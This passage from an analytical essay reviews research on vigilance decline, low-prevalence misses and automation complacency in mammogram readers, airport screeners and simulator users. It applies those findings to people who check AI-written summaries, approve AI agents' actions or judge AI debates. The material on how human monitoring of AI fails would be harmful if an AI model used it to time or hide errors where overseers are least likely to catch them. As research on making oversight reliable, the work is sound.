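More recent theories explain the decline as a way of saving effort. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these, Rubinstein's 2020 dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people still have the resources to search carefully but conserve them, often without deciding to, by searching faster and reporting fewer targets. Hits, false alarms and time per item should then all fall together. Professional baggage screeners showed this pattern in a 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, which compared four one-hour blocks of work. After the first hour, the screeners caught fewer threats, raised fewer false alarms and worked faster.

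If reviewers lose attention because they are exhausted, rest should help in both the laboratory and deployment. If they are saving effort, how much they save may depend on what they lose by missing something, and participants in most laboratory studies lose very little.

### What happened over a million mammograms

Researchers have rarely tested whether this loss of attention occurs in real jobs. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the effect in the Medline database, but only four earlier studies of people at work. Two of the four concerned radar operators. A British report from 1944 found that detection of submarines dropped after 30 minutes and detection of aircraft after 45 minutes, but it did not give the number of operators. The other study mixed simulated data into live air traffic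 and found no decline among 16 operators.

A much larger test took place in England's breast screening programme, where two specialists separately examine each woman's mammograms, working through batches with a median size of 35. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reasoned that if attention fades during a batch, two readers who follow the same order will be at their worst for the same women. If one reader starts from the other end, every woman near the beginning or end of the batch gets at least one fresh reader, and the pair should find more cancers.

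The researchers randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1,194,147 women, to be read by two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. Pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, a difference well within chance. Using opposite orders also did not affect how often the two readers disagreed.

That result might only mean that the batches were too short, since 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes. Many specialists read several batches in a row, however, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues returned to the trial's records to study longer stretches. For 360 specialists, they counted how many women's mammograms each had examined since last going 20 minutes without entering a decision. The data covered 1,069,566 women. Screening had detected cancer in 8,761 of them, and another 2,046 had a cancer diagnosed from symptoms within three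 years. The researchers could therefore estimate how many cancers the specialists missed, a number that organisations usually lack for AI review.

Sensitivity, the medical term for the hit rate, did not change significantly over 200 cases, which took most of the experts more than two hours. But the experts recalled fewer women for further tests as a session went on, from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% by the 40th case, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. They also became faster, averaging 73.7 seconds per case at the start and 55.1 seconds by the 200th. Their discriminability stayed about the same while their criterion rose. In a national programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would amount to 28,400 women a year.

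Easier cases later in the batch are unlikely to explain why the experts recalled fewer women as they went on, because some experts read the batches in reverse order. Recall rates and reading times fell in both directions, with about half a million women's mammograms in each. The researchers also checked whether the experts who worked longest were just fast readers who recalled few women, and found the same pattern in sessions of every length. Neither check removes the effect of experts choosing when to stop. An expert who felt tired after 60 cases could take a break, so the results for the 200th case come from people who felt able to continue.

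Sensitivity did not change significantly, but it may still have fallen slightly. For every five additional women, the odds that an expert detected a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to about 8% fewer cancers found, with a range from 21% fewer to 3% more. The evidence against a sharp early drop like Mackworth's is stronger. In the trial report, the odds of detecting a cancer at the 40th case were 0.987 times those at the first, and even the lower end of the interval, 0.929, implies a loss of about 7%.

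### The Norwegian result

A large Norwegian study found a loss. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. They estimated accuracy at different positions in a batch, defined as a run of readings without a break of 15 minutes or more. The d′ and c values in the table below come from applying the formulas to their estimates.

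| Position in batch | Cancers detected per 1,000 readings | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 3.8 | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 3.6 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 3.4 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

The hit rate fell by six points over 290 readings, but d′, which measures the ability to tell cancers from normal cases, hardly changed. Nearly all of the loss is consistent with radiologists still recognising cancer but becoming more reluctant to flag a case. Their median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th reading to 23 seconds at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading explained about 17% of the change in cancers detected.

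The Norwegian hit rates are too high in one respect, because the study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, which leaves out cancers that both missed. The order of cases was also a problem. Readings in the first three positions led to 7.2 detected cancers per 1,000, compared with 3.8 beyond the 66th position, apparently because staff sometimes alerted radiologists to suspicious cases, which they then read first. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three positions from their estimates, but without reversed batches they could not show that later positions were free of the same bias.

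Still, the English and Norwegian results are closer than they first appear. Norwegian radiologists detected about 10% fewer cancers at the 200th reading than at the 10th, and the central English estimate is a loss of about 8% over 200 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that becoming stricter lowers English readers' cancer detection less because they start by recalling many women with only minimal signs of cancer, so most of the women they stop recalling are healthy. English readers also spend longer on each case than the Norwegian radiologists, so they may have more time to spare.

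Both studies imply that a test made up of the first few cases overestimates how much people flag, because they flag more at the start of a session than later. In the English data, the recall rate at the start is 44% higher than at the 200th case. The starting rate also depends on the length of the previous rest. Experts began by recalling about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, but the figure was 4.7% when the researchers included sessions that followed breaks as short as 20 minutes. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier English study of four years of records from seven readers, found higher recall in the first ten cases after a break of more than an hour. Participants who arrive fresh for a single test are therefore likely to be at their most cautious.

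These results come from single sessions, and whole shifts may be different. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. About 2% of reports from their final two hours needed a major correction, compared with 1% of earlier reports. Across 2.9 million examinations, Hanna and colleagues found more major discrepancies in longer shifts and in the later part of shifts. Accuracy that does not drop sharply during two hours of mammogram reading may therefore still fall over a twelve-hour day.

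### Baggage screening over four months

Airports can measure hit rates at work because their software sometimes adds the image of a weapon or bomb to an X-ray of an ordinary bag. Buser and colleagues used these test images to follow 41 security screeners at an international airport for 18 weeks. They randomly assigned the screeners either to continue with sessions of about 20 minutes or to work for up to an hour, with the option to stop sooner if they felt tired. The analysis covered 436,512 images and left out the first two weeks, when the airport was adjusting to the longer sessions.

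Screeners working longer sessions caught 85.5% of threats, and those working the usual sessions caught 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate had no significant overall trend, but it declined when screeners were processing many images per minute. The paper's text gives the coefficient for this interaction between time and workload as positive (0.140), which would mean that a heavy load protected screeners from decline. The plotted curves and the odds ratio of 0.869 in the results table show that it should be negative.

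With the correct sign, the model's coefficients imply that when the load was one standard deviation above average, the hit rate fell from about 87% early in a session (one standard deviation before the average time) to 81% late in a session (one standard deviation after it). When the load was one standard deviation below average, the hit rate rose from about 87% to 88%. The researchers classed the load as high for only 15% of images.

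Buser and colleagues report that an earlier airport study, Meuter and Lacherez (2016), found the same interaction in sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate was stable among screeners who handled images slowly. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

Both results are difficult to explain by boredom, which should cause the most trouble when there is little to do. They also don't fit simple exhaustion, because Buser and colleagues' screeners became faster as the session went on. A better fit is that screeners were saving effort, since those with many images to process have more reason to do so. Buser and colleagues could not settle the question because they could not calculate d′. They knew how many bags screeners had sent for a manual search, but not how many of those bags were harmless.

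A much larger study suggests a slight loss of attention even in the usual 20-minute sessions. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 decisions on test images by 1,482 screeners over two years. The hit rate fell as sessions went on, and fell faster under a heavy load. At an average load, their model implies that the hit rate was roughly half a percentage point lower for relatively late images than for relatively early ones. Buser and colleagues had only 6,332 test images in their main analysis, too few to detect a change that small.

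Working in a quiet room away from passengers raised the hit rate by 1.14 points but did not stop it from declining. Screeners also became faster on the threats they missed, but hardly any faster on those they caught. Latscha and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that screeners were saving effort, although that does not obviously explain this difference.

The study by Buser and colleagues ran for four months, so it also gives some evidence about longer trends. The hit rate rose over the months in the group with longer sessions (p < 0.001) but not in the control group. Buser and colleagues attribute the changes over the study to seasonal differences in passengers and their luggage. This could reasonably explain why both groups rejected more bags and spent more time on each image, but not why the hit rate rose in only one group. Screeners may have become used to longer sessions,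 but the estimates are imprecise enough that the groups may not have differed. The small losses within sessions did not build up into a visible decline over the months, so a decline during a two-hour test is not a sound basis for predicting one over six months.

In Buser and colleagues' model of airport screening, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as session time, workload, time of day and the passing months combined. Latscha and colleagues also found that individual differences mattered more than workload and time in a session. An airport would therefore gain more by selecting and training good screeners than by changing the length of their sessions by a few minutes. A laboratory test could help select them if the people who do best on it also do best at work.

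### Why laboratories and workplaces differ

Mackworth's observers had one brief chance to notice each double jump, so they could miss one if their attention wandered for five seconds. A radiologist whose attention wanders can look at the mammogram again, because it stays on the screen until the radiologist has finished with it. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection declines when signals are fleeting but not when they remain in view.

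Control over the pace may also help people stay attentive. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better on vigilance tasks when they decide how quickly the items appear. Mammogram readers can set their own pace within limits, since they have a large volume of images to get through. Airport screeners have less control. In Buser and colleagues' study, they had at most 20 seconds to decide about each bag, and their hit rate fell when the work was busiest.

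Another difference is expertise. English mammogram readers must examine at least 5,000 women's images a year, but experience does not always prevent a decline. Backmann and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of laboratory studies in which sensitivity fell and specificity rose as readers worked through 100 chest X-rays, 60 X-rays of possible fractures or 100 chest CT scans. The analysis found no such effect for sets of 27 to 50 mammograms, which may have been too short to produce one.

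The stakes are also lower in the laboratory, where missing a double jump harms nobody, than in radiology, where missing a tumour may harm a patient. Still, Hemmerich and colleagues point to declines in attention in realistic studies of people supervising automated cars and in military surveillance, and the large airport study found one among professionals doing their normal jobs. The psychologist Hancock argues that researchers create the decline by forcing people to keep watching something they have no reason to care about, but these findings suggest that is too strong as a general claim.

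Workers who choose their own breaks can stop before their performance suffers. Screeners who could work for up to an hour averaged about 35 minutes per session, and those who answered a survey said they found it difficult to continue after an average of 39 minutes. They also reported more engagement than the control group. But choosing breaks may not itself improve detection. In a laboratory study by Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019), novices performed equally well over an hour whether they took fixed breaks or chose their own.

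Feedback gets less attention in these comparisons, although it reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Airport software immediately notifies screeners when they catch or miss one of the added threats. This feedback may partly explain why their hit rates hold up so well, and most AI review would lack it.

No field study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. The laboratory studies also differed in how well they predicted behavior at work. The 2007 experiment with professional screeners and realistic images correctly predicted that people at work would get faster and flag less. The steep early drop in detection found with the clock did not reappear among the mammogram readers.

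### Is checking AI-written text more like the clock or the mammogram?

Reviewing the insurance summaries is in most respects more like reading mammograms. A document stays on the screen, and the reader decides when to move on. The pace is also similar, since at 50 summaries an hour the insurance reviewers would spend 72 seconds on each, and the English experts averaged 69 seconds per case. If the resemblance holds, the team can expect its reviewers to speed up and flag less over a session but still be able to recognise an error when they look for one.

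But faster reading could do more harm with text than with mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain that experts can sometimes sense that a mammogram is abnormal within a quarter of a second, and they use this first impression to decide where to look. That may be why they can shorten their search without missing many more cancers. A wrong date in a well-written paragraph gives no such impression, so even experienced reviewers will probably miss it if they skim. If the document leaves out something important, there is nothing on the page to notice.

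To judge whether a summary is accurate, reviewers must also remember what the source says or keep looking back at it. Little laboratory research covers tasks that combine written symbols with comparison from memory, which made up only 8 of the 138 conditions that See and colleagues collected. In those eight, discriminability fell by slightly more on average than in the collection as a whole. But such experiments typically use single digits or letters, and a person who checks a two-page report has far more to remember and can look back much more freely.

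The work becomes more like busy baggage screening if an employer sets a quota. A reviewer who must check 400 summaries by the end of the day can choose how long to spend on any one of them, but not the total time. The airport results suggest that accuracy is most likely to fall under these conditions, so a laboratory test without a queue could overestimate the hit rate at work even if it lasts as long as a normal session.

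Watching an AI agent as it works can be closer to watching Mackworth's clock. If the agent keeps working while its actions scroll past, it sets the pace, and the person has limited time to notice a harmful action. If the agent waits for approval before each important action, the person can take as long as necessary, as when reading a mammogram. Two teams overseeing the same agent could see quite different changes in attention over a session, depending on whether the agent waits for them.

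## What happens to detection when errors are rare?

Laboratory tests can differ from jobs in how common errors are, as well as in pace and stakes. Half the summaries in the insurance team's test were faulty, whereas at work perhaps one in 50 is. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. It can appear within a single session, even when people can look for as long as they like, so it is separate from losing attention over time.

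### The same cancers in a clinic and a laboratory

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2007, Wolfe and other colleagues had people search simulated X-rays of bags for guns and knives, and misses again rose considerably when prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) attributes this mainly to a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

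Rare threats are also harder for trained staff to spot. Wolfe and colleagues later gave newly trained airport officers five sets of X-rays to examine, in which weapons and bombs were scarce except in the fourth set. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the officers spotted threats better in the fourth set, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were scarce again.

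*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) came closer to comparing a short test with ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, with each case going to one radiologist. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 each read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing they were in a study. The d′ and c values below come from applying the usual formulas to the published rates.

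| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Calculated d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Calculated c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The difference in missed cancers is too large to put down to chance, but the difference in false alarms is not. The 15 cancers that the clinic missed could be detected. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one radiologist.

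The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. A false alarm in the laboratory did not send a healthy woman for more tests, so the radiologists had less reason to avoid one. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because they would expect radiologists to try harder with apparently real patients. But a radiologist can try hard and still be reluctant to recall a healthy woman. An experiment that changed only prevalence would be difficult to run, because clinicians would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

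Psychologists who want to isolate the effect of prevalence need to separate these causes. Employers have less need to, because reviewers who move from a test to a job encounter rarer errors and higher stakes at the same time. An employer relying on a three-hour test would have predicted a hit rate of 88% for these radiologists, but their hit rate at work was 70%.

### Why rarity sometimes makes people flag more

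A 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues detected no effect of prevalence on how well readers distinguished abnormal cases from normal ones. Fourteen readers looked for lung nodules, interstitial disease and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at five levels of prevalence. The researchers measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one.

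One explanation is that the area under the ROC curve does not depend on the criterion. If readers become less suspicious of every case by the same amount, they will flag fewer cases and miss more abnormal ones, but the abnormal cases will still rank above the normal ones as often as before. The result is therefore compatible with a large change in misses.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) reanalysed the data in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* and found an unexpected change in the readers' ratings. Readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer. Their confidence rose by similar amounts for normal and abnormal cases, so they were apparently more willing to flag abnormalities, which should reduce misses.

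*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports other experiments that found the same reversal. Participants saw dots in colours between blue and purple, and when blue dots became rare, they began to call purple dots blue. They also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare.

Feedback may determine which way people shift. Lyu and colleagues repeated the task with dots, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range for the first 200 trials, and 10% did for the next 400. The 51 people in the analysis became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Their d′ hardly changed in either case.

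The researchers suggest that people without feedback can notice only how often they say "blue", and may try to keep that rate steady. People with feedback can also see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they become stricter about saying "blue". People who did the version with feedback first stayed strict in the version without it.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. Among 106 people who received feedback, misses rose when prevalence fell from 80% to 20%. Among 98 who received no feedback, false alarms rose instead, and misses did not reliably change.

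*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of 40–60% with a lower one, usually between 2% and 5%. On average, the criterion (c) was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while d′ showed no reliable change. These standard deviations mainly measure differences between people, so c itself did not rise by 1.8. The shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial, and the researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

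The average of 1.8 is probably too high. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when striking results are easier to publish. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues also warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect in workplaces that give little feedback.

Most of these experiments involve looking for something in an image, but prevalence also affects other judgements. *You shall not pass* asked people to check faces against identity documents. They missed a larger share of the mismatches when mismatches were rare, mainly because their criterion changed. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* had novices and experts tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. When targets were rare, both groups became stricter if they received feedback, but neither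 shifted significantly without it.

The insurance reviewers would get lopsided feedback, because the team rechecks only the summaries they flag. If they hear about their 98 false alarms in a week but not about the four errors they missed, they will probably start to flag less. Radiologists get similarly lopsided feedback, since follow-up tests soon show whether a woman they recalled has cancer, while a missed cancer may not be found for years. This may be why the radiologists in the clinic flagged less even though nobody gave them feedback on every case.

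### The multiple-decision model

A stricter criterion is only part of what happens in a search. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) proposes a model in which people make many small decisions about a single image.

1. The person attends to one item in the image and judges how much it looks like a target.
2. If the evidence exceeds the person's criterion, they report a target.
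3. If it does not, they move on to another item.
4. If they find nothing before they reach a *quitting threshold*, which governs how long they are willing to search, they stop and report that there is no target.

When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one (the criterion rises) and give up searching sooner (the quitting threshold falls). In Wolfe and Van Wert's experiments, the criterion and the time people took to report "no target" varied with prevalence, but d′ and the time they took to report a target did not. Stopping early leaves d′ about the same because a person who examines fewer items also has fewer chances to mistake a harmless one for a target, so hits and false alarms tend to fall together.

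Expectation alone can change how long people search. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists. The radiologists read sets of 30 chest X-rays. Each set contained 15 abnormal X-rays, but the researchers told the radiologists to expect 9, 15 or 22. The radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds on each normal X-ray when told to expect 9 abnormal ones, and 17–18 seconds when told to expect 22.

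A person checking an AI-written summary also makes a series of small decisions, one for each statement. Suppose the summary gives the wrong date for an accident. The reviewer may notice that the date differs from the one in the claim file but assume there is an innocent explanation, which depends on the criterion. Or the reviewer may approve the summary before reaching the date, which depends on the quitting threshold. Software that highlights every date would help a reviewer who stops early, but not one who sees the discrepancy and dismisses it.

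Habit can cause misses too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "no target" sometimes respond before they have finished deciding. A reviewer who presses the same approval key hundreds of times a day could make this mistake. A button to undo the last decision might let the reviewer correct some of these errors.

### How accuracy can rise while misses triple

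Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 2 and half the test items are wrong. If their criterion is neutral (c = 0), their hit rate is the share of a normal curve below d′/2 − c, which is 1 standard deviation above the mean, or 84%. Their false-alarm rate is the share below −d′/2 − c, which is 1 standard deviation below the mean, or 16%.

The reviewers then start work on items of which 1% are wrong, and their criterion rises to 1. Their hit rate is now 50%, the share of the curve below 0, and their false-alarm rate is 2.3%, the share below −2. The table applies both criteria to 10,000 items that contain 100 errors.

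| | Neutral criterion (c = 0) | Stricter criterion (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 84 | 50 |
| Errors missed | 16 | 50 |
| Sound items flagged | 1,571 | 225 |
| Correct decisions | 84% | 97% |

The stricter reviewers miss three times as many errors, but their overall accuracy rises from 84% to 97%. A manager who tracked only the percentage of correct decisions would think the reviewers had improved since the test.

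The stricter criterion is not necessarily a mistake. If a missed error is k times as costly as a false alarm, and p is the prevalence of errors, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′

The best criterion is 0 when half the items are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If only 1% of items are wrong, it rises to 2.3, and reviewers would catch only about 10% of errors. At that prevalence, a criterion of 1 is best if missing an error is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm, and a neutral criterion is best if it is 99 times as bad. Evans and colleagues likewise consider caution about reporting rare events sensible in most of life but say it may be harmful in cancer screening. An employer who wants reviewers to keep a neutral criterion should therefore tell them how much worse it is to miss an error than to raise a false alarm.

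A test with 50% errors can still help to estimate the hit rate at work if d′ stays the same. The team only has to combine the test's d′ with the false-alarm rate at work, which it can observe:

z(hit rate at work) = d′ in the test + z(false-alarm rate at work)

The insurance reviewers had a d′ of 2.12 in their test. If their false-alarm rate at work is 3%, the formula gives a z of 0.24, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 60%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to look for the missed errors.

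The published mammogram results allow a rough check of this method. Combining the laboratory d′ of 1.79 with the clinic's false-alarm rate of 20% predicts a hit rate of 83%. The actual hit rate in the clinic was 70%, so the prediction is too high, though closer than the laboratory's 88%. The gap may be due to sampling error, because the clinic figures come from only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly have been as low as 10%, which would lower the prediction to 69%. Alternatively, the radiologists may have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases in the clinic, for instance because of interruptions.

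An average hit rate can also hide very poor detection of the rarest kinds of error. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used data from millions of trials of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game, and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. The article's medical example is architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, compared with about 0.5% for cancer as a whole. Similarly, 2% of insurance summaries might contain an error, while only 0.05% contain an invented policy exclusion. Reviewers could catch most wrong dates and names but miss nearly all the invented exclusions.

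### Automation complacency within a session

People may also miss errors because they trust the system that produces the work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on this. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the system missed. For some people, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose system alternated.

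*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 people, gives more detail. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability, the system corrected 14 and left two for the person to find. At low reliability, it corrected nine and left seven. After the fourth block, people whose automation varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the failures, while detection stayed low in the constant-reliability group. When the researchers switched off the automated monitoring for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not match the variable-reliability group.

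Rarity cannot explain this difference. People with variable reliability detected a larger share of failures, even though they had an average of 4.5 to find in each block and people with constant low reliability had seven. The researchers think people who see a system behave consistently make up their minds about it early and stop questioning it. They also found no significant difference between constant high and constant low reliability. But an even split of the 24 people would put only six in each of those conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of how often the system failed.

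Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later studies in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and also concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. A person who only checks insurance summaries may therefore be less at risk than a programmer who approves an AI agent's actions while writing other code. An oversight test that gives people nothing else to do could miss complacency entirely.

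With current AI systems, it is often hard to tell whether people miss errors because they trust the system or because errors are rare. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed far fewer of a coding agent's silent defects just after the agent produced a correct solution than just after it visibly failed. A correct solution makes errors seem rarer and the agent more trustworthy, so the result fits either explanation.

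A team could separate the effects of trust and rarity by changing one at a time. It could measure the effect of trust by giving two groups of reviewers the same summaries, 2% of them faulty, after one group had worked with a reliable system and the other with an erratic one. It could measure the effect of rarity by varying the share of faulty summaries while keeping the reviewers' experience of the system the same. The second comparison must be brief, because reviewers who keep finding errors will also lose trust in the system.

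The distinction matters because the solutions differ. Replacing a trusted AI system with an unfamiliar one might make reviewers more careful for a while, even if the new system makes errors just as rarely. Reviewers who miss errors because they expect few need a reason to expect more, or to flag items when they are less certain.

### When one of two answers is always wrong

Judges in the main debate experiments choose between two answers, one of which is always wrong. Because every case contains an error, judges cannot approve everything, and the rarity of errors cannot make them stricter.

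Choosing between two answers is also easier than judging one. A judge who compares a right answer with a wrong one can use the difference between two impressions. This difference averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 times that of a single impression. The chance of choosing correctly is therefore the share of the normal curve below d′/√2, which is 92% for a d′ of 2. Judges with the same ability who see one answer at a time catch 84% of the wrong ones with a neutral criterion, or 50% with a criterion of 1. A score of 92% in a debate experiment could thus correspond to catching half the errors at work, with no change in the judges' ability.

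In deployment, one AI system might propose an answer and another might argue against it. If the proposed answer is right 99% of the time, the opponent will be wrong in 99% of debates. Khan and colleagues found that judges were right 88% of the time on average with debate. Suppose that rate holds whichever side is telling the truth. In 10,000 debates, the judges would catch 88 of the 100 wrong proposals but also reject 1,188 correct ones, so 93% of their rejections would be mistakes. Judges who learned this would have good reason to demand stronger arguments from the opponent before rejecting a proposal, and would then catch fewer than 88% of the errors.

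Debate might still cope better with rare errors than consultancy. The opponent points to the supposed mistake, so the judge doesn't have to search for it and is less likely to stop before reaching it. A consultant defending a wrong answer has no reason to point out its flaw. But a judge who has watched the opponent lose 50 debates in a row may stop taking its arguments seriously.

The main human debate experiments did not vary the share of wrong proposals, so they cannot show which of these effects is larger. Varying it would be expensive, because people would have to judge 2,500 debates to include 50 wrong proposals at a prevalence of 2%. That is about two and a half times the number of judgments in Khan and colleagues' final test.

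### Can training bursts or planted errors help?

Researchers have had little success in making people find more rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including having two people search together, making people respond more slowly and adding other targets that appeared more often. The only method that increased detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets, without feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

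The airport officers' improvement after their fourth set of bags suggests that bursts can help trained staff too. But that experiment measured the benefit only in the next set of bags, so it does not show whether employers should schedule a burst every hour or every week. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, reports that nobody had yet tried bursts in radiology.

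Bursts appear to work by changing the criterion, so whether they are useful depends on the consequences of mistakes. In the earlier example with 100 errors among 10,000 items, lowering the criterion from 1 to 0 would catch 34 more errors but flag 1,346 more sound items, or about 40 for each additional error. If rechecking a flagged item takes two minutes, each extra error caught requires about 80 minutes of rechecking. That may be worthwhile to catch a wrong drug dosage but not a spelling mistake.

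Planting known errors throughout the work is an alternative to separate bursts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments that added fake targets to a simulated breast-screening task. People caught more of the real targets, but in one experiment they also raised almost three times as many false alarms, and they were no better at telling targets from normal images. Planted errors may also help mainly with errors of the same kind, so planting only wrong dates may not help reviewers find more invented exclusions.

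Some researchers have deliberately given people false feedback about their performance. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which people were more willing to report targets after being told that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammography task, and people became too willing to flag. An employer would have to keep up the deception for months, and reviewers who discovered it might stop believing any feedback. Honest feedback about planted errors carries less of this risk.

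Bursts and planted errors may not reduce complacency. Reviewers who know that the team planted the errors they just found have no new reason to doubt the AI system. They may look harder only while they think the queue could contain a planted error.

Making errors easier to recognise avoids the trade-off between misses and false alarms. For example, if showing each statement beside the relevant source passage raised d′ from 2 to 3, reviewers could catch 84% of errors instead of 50% while keeping their false-alarm rate at 2.3%.

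## Do test scores predict how radiologists perform over years?

The airport results suggest that choosing good reviewers matters more than adjusting their hours. If so, employers need a short test that identifies good reviewers. Mammography offers the most direct evidence on whether a test can do this. Many of the people who read screening mammograms have both a score on a *test set* (a fixed group of cases with known answers) and years of recorded decisions about real patients. Many of the cancers they miss are found later, because a second reader notices them or the woman develops symptoms.

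The tests are short compared with the job. In *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022), Australian radiologists took an average of 82 to 86 minutes to read a set of 60 cases. English readers must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, which would take about 96 hours at their average pace.

### The same mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not seen. On average, the radiologists had performed better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and their results had varied less from one radiologist to another there (p < 0.01). The *laboratory effect* is a difference in performance that arises because people know they are in a study and nothing depends on their decisions. If this effect explains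 the result, short tests underestimate people's accuracy at work and exaggerate the differences between them.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite. They had each of ten expert readers in New South Wales reread 200 of their own past cases, one to five years after the original decisions. Some readings took place in the reader's usual clinic and others in a laboratory. Overall accuracy differed significantly between the original readings and the test in only a few comparisons, and in each of those it was higher in the test. Median hit rates were also higher in the test, but not significantly.

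Part of the conflict may come from differences in the information readers had. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the 2008 study could use computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Their own experiment suggests that such differences matter. Five readers took the test without the women's earlier mammograms, and their confidence ratings differed more from their original ratings than was the case for readers who had the earlier mammograms. Among readers who had them, taking the test in a clinic or a laboratory made no significant difference.

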